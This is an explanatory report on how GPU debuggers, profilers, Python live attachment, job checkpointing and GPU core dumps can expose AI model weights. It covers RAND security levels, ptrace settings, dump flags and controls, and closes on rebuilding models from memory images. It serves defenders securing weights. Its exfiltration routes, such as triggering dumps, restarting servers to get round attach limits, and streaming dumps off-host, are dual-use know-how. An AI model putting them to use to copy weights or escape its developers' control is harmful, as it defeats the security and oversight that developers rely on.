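# Debuggers, profilers and crash dumps as routes that copy model weights out of GPU memory

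## Where model weights sit while a model runs, and who can read them

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has the weights and code to run them can run the model, so AI companies keep the weights of their most capable models secret and sell access to the models' answers. Companies can encrypt the weights in storage. But while a model is training or answering requests, its weights must be in the memory of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic, and they are normally unencrypted there.

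Engineers have everyday tools for finding faults in programs. A debugger pauses a running program and shows the values it holds. A profiler records which operations ran and for how long. A crash dump is a file that preserves a program's state at the moment it failed. Some versions of all three can copy weights.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, singles out weights because a thief who takes them gets the results of all the computing power, data and algorithmic work that went into training. The thief still needs hardware to run the model, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), and the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret and which the weights may reveal. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The *International AI Safety Report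 2026*, however, lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Both can be correct if a leak by someone who already held a copy does not count as theft.

### From storage to the GPU

The weights start out as files on a storage server. When a server starts the model, a loading program fetches the files, obtains the decryption key and places the weights in host memory, the ordinary memory of the server that houses the GPUs. The program then uses the GPU driver, the system software that controls the GPU, to copy them into device memory, the GPU's own memory. Some installations load the weights straight from storage into device memory. Otherwise, a copy can remain in host memory after the transfer, because operating systems and loading programs keep recently read data in case it is needed again.

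During training, the weights change at every step, and the job periodically writes a checkpoint, a full copy of the current weights, back to storage.

Encrypting the weights in device memory as well would do little against a debugger. The GPU's arithmetic units can only work on unencrypted numbers, and they need many gigabytes of weights for every token a large language model produces. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force of security engineers, treats it as a fixed constraint that sensitive data "must exist unencrypted during computation". Hardware can encrypt what lies in the memory chips and decrypt it on the way to the processor, as some server processors do for host memory. This helps against someone who probes or removes the chips, but a debugger reads through the processor and so receives the decrypted values.

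### Who can read device memory

A running program, or process, requests device memory from the driver. The driver reserves a region for the process until it releases the memory or ends, and sets up the GPU's address tables so that other processes cannot reach that region. On a shared server, this keeps one user's job from reading another's weights. The separation is not perfect. RAND cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw made public in January 2024 that let a malicious process on the same machine extract private GPU memory.

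Debugging tools don't need to exploit a security flaw, because they work with the operating system's permission. An engineer can start a program under a debugger or attach the debugger to a program that is already running. The operating system decides whether to allow this based on the user's identity, regardless of how valuable the data is. On Linux, users can generally attach to processes that run under their own account, within limits that an administrator can tighten. Someone who controls the account that runs the model can therefore often access the same data as the model's process.

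An administrator can attach to any process on the server, change where crash files go, replace the driver and switch off protective settings. Attackers have long used these rights to read host memory. The NotPetya malware of 2017, one of RAND's examples, used a tool called mimikatz to extract passwords from memory, then used them to get into other machines.

Most AI jobs run in containers, which package a program with its libraries and limit its view of the server. Each container has its own files and list of processes, but it shares the operating system's core and the GPU driver with everything else on the machine. A user inside one container normally cannot see into another, but an administrator of the server can see into all of them.

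How many people hold such rights depends on what the machine is for. On a training cluster, the linked GPU servers on which a developer trains a model, code changes constantly and jobs often fail, so the engineers who fix them want to inspect them as they run. A production inference node, a server that runs a finished model to answer users' requests, keeps running the same program, so few people need to log in. In an on-premises deployment, another organisation runs the model on its own servers, and its staff are the administrators.

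The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to weights. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's benchmark for stopping insiders would let up to 50 people access the weights directly on an isolated network and 20 make copies.

### Three questions to ask of every tool

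Debuggers, profilers and crash dumps differ greatly in how much they expose, depending on whether the tool can read memory contents, whether it stores them in a file, and whether that file can leave the protected machines.

Many tools don't read memory contents, which include the weights. They collect only metadata: timings, function names, allocation sizes, and the shapes of tensors (the arrays of numbers that a model works with). Metadata can reveal a model's architecture, which is valuable to a competitor, but running the model also requires the weights.

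A GPU core dump, the file in which the driver records the GPU's state after a crash, stays on disk until somebody deletes it, whereas a value on a debugger's screen disappears when the engineer closes the window. In the meantime, a backup may include the dump, or an engineer may send it to a colleague in a bug report. The access rules of its folder also apply to it, and these may be looser than the rules for the original weights.

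The choice of tool affects whether the file can leave the machine less than who can read the folder, which services collect crash files automatically, and how much data the network lets out. A debugger with full access to memory on a machine that data cannot leave may be a smaller risk than a tool with less access that uploads its results every night.

### How long it takes to send the weights out

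The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits. Transferring them over a connection of 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 100 megabits per second, it takes about 22 hours.

A model of this size does not fit on one GPU. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, has 80 gigabytes (GB) of device memory in its standard version. Developers therefore split the weights over several GPUs, and the part that one GPU holds is called a shard. With an even split over eight larger GPUs, each shard is 125 GB. Each GPU may hold some complete layers or a slice of every layer. Either way, a memory dump from a single GPU yields an eighth of the model, which will not run on its own. This gives limited protection, because the eight GPUs often sit in one server and an administrator there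 can reach all of them. Smaller models often fit on a single GPU, in which case one dump can contain all the weights.

| What someone sends | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model, one byte per weight | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
| Whole model, reduced to four bits per weight | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 11 hours |
| One shard of eight, one byte per weight | 125 GB | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |

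The table has a four-bit row because RAND advises defenders to assume a thief needs only four bits of each weight. Models still perform decently at that precision. RAND also says that a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. It advises treating the effective size as no more than a tenth of the actual size. For the example model, a tenth is 100 GB, which takes 13 minutes to transfer at 1 Gbit/s.

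These times explain why several proposals cap the outgoing connection itself. One of RAND's examples is a server limited to sending 400 kilobytes an hour, which would need about 285 years to send the full terabyte. The experts disagreed about this too. Some called such caps very useful and compatible with normal work, while others called them ineffective and harmful to it. Thiergart and colleagues favor caps enforced by hardware, on the stated assumption that the model is much larger than anything that legitimately has to cross the boundary. That assumption easily holds for text answers but not for a crash dump of a full GPU, so a strict cap would also stop an engineer from sending such a dump to a vendor for diagnosis.

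### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

Much of the vocabulary for discussing weight theft comes from the RAND report. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and scores how likely a single operation by each class is to succeed with each vector against an average technology company. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and a score of 5 means more than 80%. From this the report derives five security levels, one for each class of attacker. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

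| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Basic encryption in storage and over untrusted networks; a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, with 256-bit encryption and managed keys; checks for stray copies |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Access only through interfaces that make copying hard |
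| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level attackers | Hardware limits on output; confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or sealed hardware modules that cannot output the weights |

RAND calls for encryption in storage and in transit at the bottom of its security scale, but doesn't call for protecting weights in use until SL4. At that level it calls for confidential computing, which includes NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, a GPU setting that blocks debugging tools. Researchers have since used these levels as a threat model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), for instance, describes a scheme for moving from SL3 to SL4 by making covert copying take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

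Debuggers, profilers and crash dumps fit under several of RAND's 38 attack vectors, although no vector has any of them in its name. A forgotten dump file is an example of "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data", a vector that RAND illustrates with leftover training checkpoints. An intruder who takes over an engineer's account also gets the engineer's permission to attach a debugger.

RAND addresses debugging software at SL3, the level meant to stop insiders, where even authorised users may not read the weights directly. They can work through functions that the security team has reviewed, run any code they like on a machine with capped output, or use a network without outside connections. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model), meet none of these conditions because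 they give full access to the weights. It also warns that code that reads a single weight by its position can extract them all if it is repeated enough times. Reading a value by its position is a basic function of a debugger. RAND's objection is more to how the software is usually used than to the software itself, since a debugger on a machine with capped output would meet its terms.

RAND warns that an attacker might disrupt a critical service on purpose, hoping that staff under pressure will connect debugging devices to a system that should stay isolated. At SL5, RAND rules out such connections even while production is down.

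Later work has mostly extended the framework rather than revised it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five levels for weights and adds five more, with 44 attack vectors, for the techniques and know-how behind a model. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked what the field should do next, placing confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, an undated guide to deployment, lists controls for model weights that include encryption at rest and in transit and role-based access restrictions, but none for weights in memory.

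The SL5 draft comes closest to excluding debugging tools, though it doesn't mention debuggers, profilers or crash dumps. Thiergart and colleagues would confine weights to enclaves, which are isolated parts of the network where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run, and would ban interactive coding environments there. Most current debugging would break those rules, although a tested and signed debugger might be allowed. The draft also places training and interpretability research inside the enclaves, and people doing either regularly need to see what is in memory.

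## CUDA-GDB: reading GPU memory from a running job

CUDA-GDB is NVIDIA's debugger for programs built on CUDA, its platform for GPU programming. It extends GDB, the standard open-source debugger on Linux, so that an engineer can follow the CPU and GPU parts of a program in one session. The engineer can read and change values in GPU memory, then let the job continue. Ordinary researchers use the tool too. *CUDA GDB*, a guide from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) in the United States, shows users of the Polaris supercomputer how to run it on NVIDIA A100 GPUs.

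### What the engineer sees

A GPU runs each function in many parallel threads. Its global memory is a large pool that all threads can use, and it holds a model's weights. Shared memory is a small, fast work area for a group of threads, and local memory belongs to a single thread. According to NVIDIA's manual, *CUDA-GDB* (2026), the debugger's print command can show data in all three, including anything the program allocated with cudaMalloc, the standard request for device memory. PyTorch, the software framework used in much of AI development, gets its GPU memory through cudaMalloc by default, so the command can reach the weights of a model running in PyTorch.

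The manual demonstrates this on a program that reverses the bits of the numbers 0 to 255. In eight bits, 1 is 00000001, and its reversal, 10000000, is 128. The program copies the numbers into an array in device memory and starts 256 GPU threads, each of which reverses one number in shared memory. The engineer sets a breakpoint, a line at which the program should stop, just before the threads write their results back to device memory. When the program stops there, the engineer prints the start of the array in shared memory and sees 0, 128, 64, 192, the reversals of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

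The engineer can also read the array by address. In the manual's example, the array starts at address 0x20 and each number takes four bytes, so 0x24 holds 128 and 0x28 holds 64. A model's weights are also arrays, with billions of entries instead of 256. RAND warns about this kind of access by position.

Engineers usually compile a special version of a program for debugging, which includes variable names and source line numbers but runs more slowly because the compiler leaves out its optimisations. Production code normally lacks these names and line numbers, which makes the weights harder to find but no harder to read. NVIDIA's *Device State Inspection* reference lists a function that returns the contents of global memory at any given address, without needing a variable name.

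### How the debugger stops the GPU

CUDA-GDB reaches the GPU through a debugging interface that comes with the driver. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the interface sets out what happens when a debugger attaches to a running job:

1. The debugger attaches to the job's process on the main processor, which freezes.
2. It checks whether the process has loaded the CUDA driver. If not, there is no GPU work to inspect.
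3. It signals the driver to start the debugging engine, and lets the process run briefly while the engine gathers information.
4. The process stops again, along with all the GPUs it uses.

A debugger has to pause a GPU to read its state, because the interface returns an error if the GPU is running. During the pause, an inference node stops responding, and in a training job the other GPUs soon have to wait for the paused one. An operator who monitors for stalls would probably notice a long session, although an ordinary hang looks much the same from outside.

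One CUDA-GDB session covers all the GPUs that a process uses. Large training jobs usually run a separate process for each GPU, so each session reaches only one shard. In NVIDIA's example of a job on two servers, an engineer logs in to each server and attaches a debugger. For large jobs, NVIDIA recommends commercial debuggers that handle many processes at once.

Any debugger can use the interface, so deleting CUDA-GDB from a server still leaves it available to other debuggers. NVIDIA lists "policy free" first among the interface's design principles. In software, this usually means that a component carries out requests and lets others decide who may make them. NVIDIA's *General* reference for the interface identifies the engine as a separate library, which every debugging session has used since CUDA 13.1. Debian's *NVIDIA CUDA Debugger Library* page lists it as a package separate from the driver.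 A server without that package should be unable to debug GPU code at all, though an administrator could reinstall it.

### Who may attach

On Linux, one process inspects and controls another through a system call named ptrace. CUDA-GDB has to pass the ptrace checks before it can get to the GPU. Linux kernel documentation describes a machine-wide setting, ptrace_scope, with four levels:

| Level | Who may attach to a running process |
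|---|---|
| 0 | Any process under the same user account |
| 1 | Under the same account, only a process that started the target, directly or through others, or a debugger that the target has named |
| 2 | Only processes with the ptrace capability, a right that administrators normally hold |
| 3 | Nobody, until the machine restarts |

Administrators can attach at every level except 3. At level 0, a program can ask Linux to mark it as not "dumpable", which stops other programs under the same account from attaching to it but doesn't stop an administrator.

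The default level depends on the version of Linux. Ubuntu, for example, ships with level 1. NVIDIA tells engineers who run into this restriction to start the debugger as an administrator or set the level to 0, and explains how to make the change permanent. The setting applies to the whole machine, so lowering it for one debugging session can leave every later job on that server open to other processes under the same account. Some systems don't have the setting, and Linux then applies the same-account rule of level 0. *Skip yama/ptrace_scope check if unavailable in cuda-gdb attach*, a post on NVIDIA's forum, reports that the setting is missing on Piz Daint, a Swiss supercomputer.

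At level 1, an engineer can still start a job under the debugger, because a debugger is allowed to trace a process it started. Someone who can restart a model server can therefore often get around the restriction, though the restart will be visible.

Containers can also block CUDA-GDB. Docker, a widely used container system, does not grant the ptrace capability by default, and NVIDIA instructs engineers to add it when they start a container for debugging. Whoever writes the container's launch settings therefore decides whether people inside it can use CUDA-GDB. The restriction does not apply to an administrator of the host server.

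CUDA-GDB can also debug a job over a network. A small server program, cuda-gdbserver, runs next to the job and listens on a network port, and the engineer connects to it from another computer. The server needs permission to attach to the job, but the engineer's computer only needs to reach the port, because GDB's remote protocol has no login of its own. An operator has to protect the port with a firewall or an encrypted login connection. The values the engineer reads are sent to the engineer's computer as a normal part of the session.

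Level 3 is the strictest of these settings, and an operator has to choose it. Engineers then lose the ability to inspect a job that has hung or failed. NVIDIA illustrates the debugger's value with a program that has one invalid memory address among the data for 512 threads. CUDA-GDB at first reports the wrong line and the wrong thread. When the engineer steps slowly through the suspect lines, the debugger finds the right line and narrows the fault down to 32 threads. An optional setting pauses a job that hits such an error and keeps its memory intact until a debugger attaches.

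Much of this debugging doesn't need the real weights. An invalid address will usually cause the same error in a copy of the model with random weights, so engineers can look for it on a separate machine. Faults that depend on the actual values, such as a number that grows too large late in a training run, are harder to reproduce there.

### Virtual GPUs

NVIDIA's vGPU software lets several virtual machines share one physical GPU. It disables debuggers and profilers by default, and the operator of the physical server must enable them separately for each virtual machine. A customer with administrator rights inside a virtual machine cannot enable them from there.

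This default protects few large models. An operator can also give a virtual machine a whole GPU in pass-through mode, which bypasses the vGPU manager and its default. NVIDIA's list of GPUs with debugger support under vGPU includes workstation cards and smaller data-centre GPUs such as the L4 and T4, but not the H100. On a GPU without virtualisation, the operating system's ptrace rules are the main barrier, unless the operator has turned on confidential computing mode, which blocks CUDA-GDB unless devtools mode is enabled.

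### Code inside the process

These rules all govern one process inspecting another, so code already running inside the model's process needs no such permission. The bit-reversal program, for example, copies its results from device memory to host memory with cudaMemcpy, a function that CUDA programs use routinely. A training job does much the same when it saves a checkpoint. An operator cannot remove this ability without breaking the program.

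A typical AI program loads dozens of software packages, and each has the same access. In December 2022, some people who installed the nightly test version of PyTorch received a malicious package named torchtriton, which collected login keys and other files and sent them to an outside server. Such a package runs in the same processes that hold the weights, although torchtriton did not target them. Restricting debuggers doesn't help against this kind of attack. Defenses that do help include limits on what can leave the machine and rules about which code may run, such as the signed code that Thiergart and colleagues require in their enclaves.

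Python 3.14, released in October 2025, added a supported way to put new code into a running process. Pablo Galindo Salgado, Matt Wozniski and Ivona Stojanovic proposed it in PEP 768, a formal proposal for changing Python. A debugging tool writes the location of a script into the process's memory and sets a flag. The process's Python interpreter checks the flag at points where it can safely pause and, if it is set, runs the script as part of the program.

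Most AI developers write in Python, so a Python script can be more convenient than CUDA-GDB. The script can refer to the model and other objects by the names the program uses, and it can call any PyTorch function, whereas CUDA-GDB shows addresses and individual values. Monitoring for stalls won't reliably detect a script because a script, unlike CUDA-GDB, doesn't have to stop the GPU.

On Linux, the ptrace rules also govern this feature, because the tool has to write into another process's memory. The feature is on by default in Python 3.14, but an operator can disable it with an environment variable or a start-up option, or build Python without it. An operator can also record the audit event that Python raises when it runs such a script. Without the feature, engineers lose a safe way to find out why a Python job has stalled. Before version 3.14, they injected code with general-purpose debuggers,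 which could crash the job.

### Moving a whole job out of the GPU

NVIDIA's cuda-checkpoint utility suspends a job so that it can resume later, and in doing so copies far more than a debugger normally displays. A cluster operator might use it to free GPUs for more urgent work or to move a job off a failing server.

The cuda-checkpoint utility first blocks new GPU work and waits for current work to finish. The driver then copies device memory into host memory and releases the GPU. The job is now an ordinary Linux process, which CRIU, an open-source program that saves running processes, can write to disk. To resume the job, CRIU restores the process and cuda-checkpoint copies the data back to a GPU.

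If the job runs a model, the saved data include the weights. NVIDIA does not support attaching CUDA-GDB to a job in this state, but that does not protect the weights, because ordinary tools can now read them from host memory. The files that CRIU writes need the same access rules as the original weights.

A training job that saves its own checkpoints can do without cuda-checkpoint, because when interrupted it loses only the work done since the last save. An inference server can reload its weights from storage. Operators of either could leave the utility out and lose little time, but a shared cluster that often interrupts jobs would lose more.

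### AMD, Google and Amazon hardware

ROCgdb, AMD's debugger, is the closest equivalent to CUDA-GDB. It also extends GDB, and it can attach to a running process, stop the work on an AMD GPU and read or change GPU memory. It depends on the same ptrace rules, and AMD's instructions for debugging in containers add the same Linux capability. A defender can treat the two tools as giving the same access.

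Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, the companies' own AI chips, have no close public counterpart to these debuggers. Google's tools for TPU customers are mainly profilers, monitoring tools and functions that programmers add to their code. For example, its JAX framework has functions that print values during a computation or pause it for inspection. Amazon's Neuron software for Trainium also includes profilers and monitors, and its language for low-level Trainium code has a function that prints values from the chip. Either company may have more powerful debuggers for its own engineers.

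The lack of a public debugger makes it harder for another process to read a TPU's or Trainium chip's memory directly, but it makes little difference to code inside the model's process. JAX can copy any of the program's arrays from a TPU to host memory, which it must do to save a checkpoint, and Neuron has a corresponding function for Trainium. Python's live attachment works the same way on these servers as on those with NVIDIA GPUs, so an operator who runs Python 3.14 on them has the same setting to check.

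## GPU core dumps: what a crash writes to disk

A GPU core dump saves the same memory that CUDA-GDB shows live, often with nobody present, to a file that an engineer can study after a fault. The feature is off by default in NVIDIA's driver. Once someone turns it on, and unless the settings exclude some regions, the driver writes every memory region it can access, including the weights if the job runs a language model.

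Engineers want these files because GPU errors are hard to locate. The CPU sends work to the GPU and continues without waiting for the result. If a GPU function reads an address outside its memory, the program often reports the error several steps later and attributes it to whatever it was doing by then. A dump preserves the GPU's state close to the moment of the fault, including which function was running.

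### From a fault to a file

When GPU core dumps are not enabled, an invalid memory access makes the program's GPU context unusable. The context is the driver's record of the program's memory and settings on the GPU. Later GPU requests return errors, but the program's CPU code keeps running until it handles the error or exits.

With core dumps on, the driver reacts as soon as the fault occurs. NVIDIA prints a sample log in its CUDA-GDB manual, from a small GPU with 14 streaming multiprocessors, the units that carry out a GPU's work. The sequence runs as follows:

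1. A GPU thread faults, and the hardware reports an exception to the driver.
2. The driver collects the state of each multiprocessor. This includes the registers, which hold the numbers that each thread is working on.
3. The driver calculates the layout of the file, which uses ELF, the standard Linux format for programs and core dumps.
4. It writes global memory into the file. In the sample log this is 1,073,741,824 bytes, or about 1.07 GB, and the log reports progress in steps of 5%.
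5. It adds a table of the GPUs and closes the file.
6. It aborts the program, which by default also produces a host core dump, a file of the program's ordinary memory.

The program appears frozen while the driver writes the dump, and killing it during that time may lose the dump. The driver can write a dump of any GPU program, however it was compiled.

An engineer can open the dump in CUDA-GDB on a computer without a GPU and use the normal commands, including those that read memory by address. This lets engineers examine a crash on a laptop or send the file to a vendor, but the dump's contents also stay readable after the file leaves the protected servers.

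### What starts a dump

Exceptions are the usual trigger, but NVIDIA documents two ways to make a dump of a job that hasn't crashed.

The driver can open a named pipe for each GPU process, which is a special file through which one program passes data to another. Writing any data to this pipe starts a dump. Engineers use it when a job hangs, since a hung GPU function raises no exception. A separate setting, also off by default, controls the feature and affects only processes that start after it is turned on. If a model server is already running without it, an intruder would have to restart the server first. When the setting is on, the pipe's file permissions determine who can start a dump. The driver runs inside the job's own process, so the ptrace limits on debuggers should make no difference.

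The other way is a command in CUDA-GDB that saves the state of the program being debugged. The command has its own options for leaving out memory, and anyone allowed to attach the debugger can use it. Compute Sanitizer, an NVIDIA tool that checks GPU programs for memory errors, can also write a dump when it finds an error.

A fault in one program can make other programs write core dumps. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs share a GPU. If one of them triggers a dump, all the others on the same MPS server fault too, and each one with core dumps enabled writes its own. A faulty test program could therefore cause the weights of a model on the same server to be written to disk.

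Confidential computing mode blocks both core dumps and CUDA-GDB unless devtools mode is on. Virtual GPUs also block both by default. NVIDIA requires explicit permission for debugging on its Jetson devices and a registry setting for debugging on Windows.

### Leaving the weights out

The driver accepts flags that change what the file contains. Most come from the CUDA-GDB manual. The two in capitals come from NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API*, the reference for configuring dumps from a program's own code. The last column applies when the engineer uses only that row's flag.

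| Flag | Effect | Can the file contain the model's weights? |
|---|---|---|
| No flags | Includes every memory region the driver can access | Yes |
| skip_global_memory | Leaves out global memory | Only fragments in registers and small memory areas |
| skip_shared_memory | Leaves out the work areas that groups of threads share | Yes |
| skip_local_memory | Leaves out memory that belongs to single threads | Yes |
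| skip_constbank_memory | Leaves out constant memory, a small area for fixed values and function arguments | Yes |
| skip_nonrelocated_elf_images | Leaves out extra copies of the compiled GPU code | Yes |
| gzip_compress | Compresses the file | Yes |
| skip_abort | Lets the program continue after the dump | Yes |
| CU_COREDUMP_FAULTED_CONTEXTS_ONLY | Includes only contexts in which a fault occurred | Yes, if the model's own context faulted |
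| CU_COREDUMP_LOG_ONLY | Logs details of the exception and writes no dump file | No file |

According to NVIDIA's manual, skip_global_memory leaves out global memory in general, but the API reference limits this to global data "that does not belong to any context". Read literally, the API reference's wording would keep the weights in the file, because they belong to the model's context. A test supports the manual's description. Kaichao You, a developer of vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, used this flag with the other memory flags on a program that had an array in GPU memory. The log in You's *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code* shows that 0 bytes of global memory were written. Operators who depend on the flag can run a test on their own driver version and look for the same line in the log.

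An older setting for "lightweight" dumps also leaves out memory. NVIDIA deprecated it in CUDA 12.5 in favour of the separate flags, and warns that mixing old and new settings in a program's code can give undefined results. Anyone auditing a cluster's launch scripts should expect to find both kinds of setting.

Setting the skip_abort flag prevents the abort that would produce a host core dump, which might hold another copy of the weights. But the flag can also hide the original error. The forum post *Cuda core dump with skip_abort will ignore an illegal memory access error* describes a test on a server with H100 GPUs. With the flag set, a program made an invalid memory access, the driver wrote its dump, and the program then ran another GPU function and printed normal-looking results. Without the flag, the same program stopped with an error. Kaichao You advises against skip_abort in *CUDA Core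 Dump*, an August 2025 guide for vLLM developers, because a job could carry on with corrupted data, which would be unacceptable in training. An operator can instead prevent host core dumps through the operating system's limits.

### How large the files are

If the one-trillion-parameter model from the background section runs on eight GPUs with 192 GB of memory each, every GPU holds a 125 GB shard and has 67 GB left, mostly for intermediate results, many derived from users' text. Serving programs normally reserve nearly all of the memory in advance, so a full dump of one GPU approaches 192 GB, and full dumps of all eight approach 1.54 TB.

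If the driver skips memory, the dump contains mainly registers and compiled code. NVIDIA's B200, a GPU of about this size, has 148 multiprocessors with 256 kilobytes of registers each, or about 39 MB in total. The registers may hold some weights that the GPU was using at the time, but even if they held only weights, that would be only 0.03% of a shard. The size of the compiled code depends on the software, so the table leaves it out.

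| | Full dump | Dump that skips memory, without compiled code |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU | Up to 192 GB | About 39 MB |
| Eight GPUs | Up to 1.54 TB | About 310 MB |
| Time to send all eight at 1 Gbit/s | 3.4 hours | 2.5 seconds |
| Time to send all eight at 100 Mbit/s | 34 hours | 25 seconds |

The strictest output cap among RAND's examples is 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, even the 310 MB would take a month to send, though a few lines of log text would fit within the cap.

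One crash may produce fewer than all eight files. If each GPU has its own process, a fault in one process writes only that GPU's shard. But the processes often map each other's GPU memory so they can exchange results quickly. If one process exits, the memory it shared becomes invalid, and the next access to it also causes a fault. A single failure can therefore leave several shards on disk. Kaichao You warns engineers about these secondary faults because they can look like real bugs.

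The full set also contains everything needed to reassemble the weights, although someone would first have to find them among the other data (see the next section). Compression does little to shrink the dumps, because trained weights have few of the repeated patterns that gzip exploits.

### Where the file goes

By default, the driver writes the dump to the job's working directory and names it with the time, hostname and process ID. An operator can instead send it to another path, a named pipe or a shell command. With a pipe or a command, the dump may never exist as a file on the server. In that case, a search of local disks for stray copies, which RAND recommends from SL2 up, would not find it.

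Engineers have ordinary reasons to send dumps off the server where they were created. Reznikov, in *Streaming CUDA core dump into the pipe*, a post on NVIDIA's forum, described building a service that collects dumps from a server running many GPU jobs. The jobs kept the server's disks busy, so Reznikov wanted to stream the dumps directly to remote storage. Initially only the first 64 bytes arrived, because the driver tried to check its position in the file, which is impossible in a pipe. NVIDIA fixed this in CUDA 11.4, and streaming is now a documented feature.

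When a job in a container fails, the system often deletes the container and any dump inside it. Kaichao You therefore recommends writing dumps to a persistent folder, where they remain after the job ends.

RAPIDS Accelerator, NVIDIA's software for Apache Spark, can copy GPU core dumps to shared storage. Spark processes large datasets on many servers at once. *GPU Core Dumps*, part of the RAPIDS Accelerator documentation, describes two methods. In the simpler one, an operator names a folder, which can be on a file system shared by the whole cluster. The software creates named pipes for the GPU driver to write to, and background threads copy the data to the folder. This method works only on clusters that use Spark's built-in manager, and the copy is incomplete if the process ends abruptly.

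The other method uses YARN, a separate cluster manager that can gather the log files of finished jobs in one place. An engineer configures the driver to write its dump into the log folder, and YARN collects it with the logs. The example settings produce a lightweight dump without memory contents. RAPIDS Accelerator notes that full dumps may be too big for this method because administrators often set low size limits for logs.

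Spark jobs mostly process tables of data, so their dumps are more likely to expose customer records than the weights of a large language model, but the method would work equally well for weights. Log storage is a poor place for weights because many people need to read logs for their work, and companies often keep logs for months.

### Who controls the settings

Engineers can configure core dumps through a job's environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. Since CUDA 12.1, they can also do it through functions in the program's own code. NVIDIA gives environment variables set before CUDA starts "permanent precedence" over settings made in code, so that the new functions would not change the behaviour of jobs that already relied on those variables.

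Under this rule, if an operator's launch settings turn dumps off or make them skip memory, the program cannot reverse that with a later call. The operator should set every variable explicitly, including the one for the named pipe, because the program can still choose a value for any variable left unset.

The same rule can also work against a security team. If the team's code excludes global memory from every dump, anyone who can edit the job's launch settings can include it again, and a review of the code would not reveal the change. In many companies, more people can edit launch settings than can change the serving program, so the settings need the same review as the code.

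Environment variables cannot restrain hostile code inside the job, because a program can change its own environment before it starts CUDA. Engineers do this routinely. The forum post *Cuda core dump does not work properly when many device assert happens* includes a short Python program that sets four core dump variables before loading PyTorch. Code with that much access could also copy the weights without a core dump. The policy is more useful against accidents, such as a debugging setting that someone forgot to remove.

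CUDA also lets a developer register one function that runs before the driver collects any data for a dump and another that runs once the file is complete. The driver waits for each function to finish. An operator could use the first to raise an alarm and the second to move the file to a restricted folder. Both functions have to be part of the program, so they cover only jobs whose developers have added them.

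### How vLLM's developers use dumps without memory

Kaichao You's guide says full dumps of large models are impractical because they run to hundreds of gigabytes, so it recommends turning on all five flags that skip memory and extra code. Skipping memory also helps defenders by keeping model weights out of the dump.

The guide advises against core dumps in production for a similar practical reason. The hardware has to check for faults before threads exit so that it can attribute an error to the right GPU threads, and this slows down GPU functions even when nothing goes wrong. The guide recommends turning the feature on only once engineers can reproduce an error reliably. NVIDIA offers a flag that removes the check at exit, at the risk that faulty threads finish before the driver can record them. With that flag set, performance is much less of a reason to avoid dumps in production, and the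 operator has to decide on security grounds.

A bug in vLLM shows how much engineers can find out without memory contents. Many language models encode the order of words by rotating pairs of numbers inside each attention head, a part of the model that relates words to one another. MRope is a version of this method for models that also handle images and video. vLLM's developers had added a GPU function for MRope that worked correctly only if the model rotated all the numbers in a head. GLM-4.5V, then a new model, rotates only some of them, so the function accessed memory it shouldn't have.

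The error message pointed to line 453 of custom_all_reduce.cuh, whose code combines results from several GPUs and had nothing to do with the bug. A core dump traced the bug to the MRope function, and the developers fixed it. They needed only the function's name for the diagnosis, and a dump includes that name even if it leaves out the contents of memory.

Kaichao You's later post, with logs from November 2025, applies the same method to jobs that hang. A hung GPU function often doesn't respond to the usual keyboard command for stopping a program, and killing the process destroys the evidence. In the post's example, a GPU function is stuck in an endless loop. Writing to the named pipe produces a dump in about 36 milliseconds, and CUDA-GDB then shows the line of code where the function is stuck. Kaichao You reports that the two techniques together uncovered a hang in vLLM that was hard to reproduce.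 The hang came from example code in CUTLASS, NVIDIA's library of fast GPU functions, and CUTLASS 4.3.0 fixed it.

To get line numbers, engineers have to build the software with extra information that vLLM's standard release omits to save space. This information describes the program, so adding it exposes no weights.

Some failures don't produce a dump. Running out of GPU memory doesn't trigger one because the error is in the driver's bookkeeping, not on the GPU. Hardware faults such as a failed connection between two GPUs don't trigger one either, because no particular thread caused them. An operator therefore loses nothing in these cases by keeping dumps off.

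A dump without memory is less useful when the fault lies in the data. It may show that a function read a wrong address but not the array the address came from. For complicated memory errors, Kaichao You recommends isolating the function, reproducing the fault in a small example and then using Compute Sanitizer. As with CUDA-GDB, this approach is harder if the fault appears only with the real weights.

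## Rebuilding a working model from a memory image

A full GPU core dump contains a model's weights, but nobody can load and run it directly like a stolen checkpoint. Researchers have rebuilt working models from such dumps by also using an image of the server's host memory from about the same time. Their tests used small models and public software, far from the models that AI companies guard most closely. The two images together usually contain the information needed, so most of the remaining obstacles are a matter of labour.

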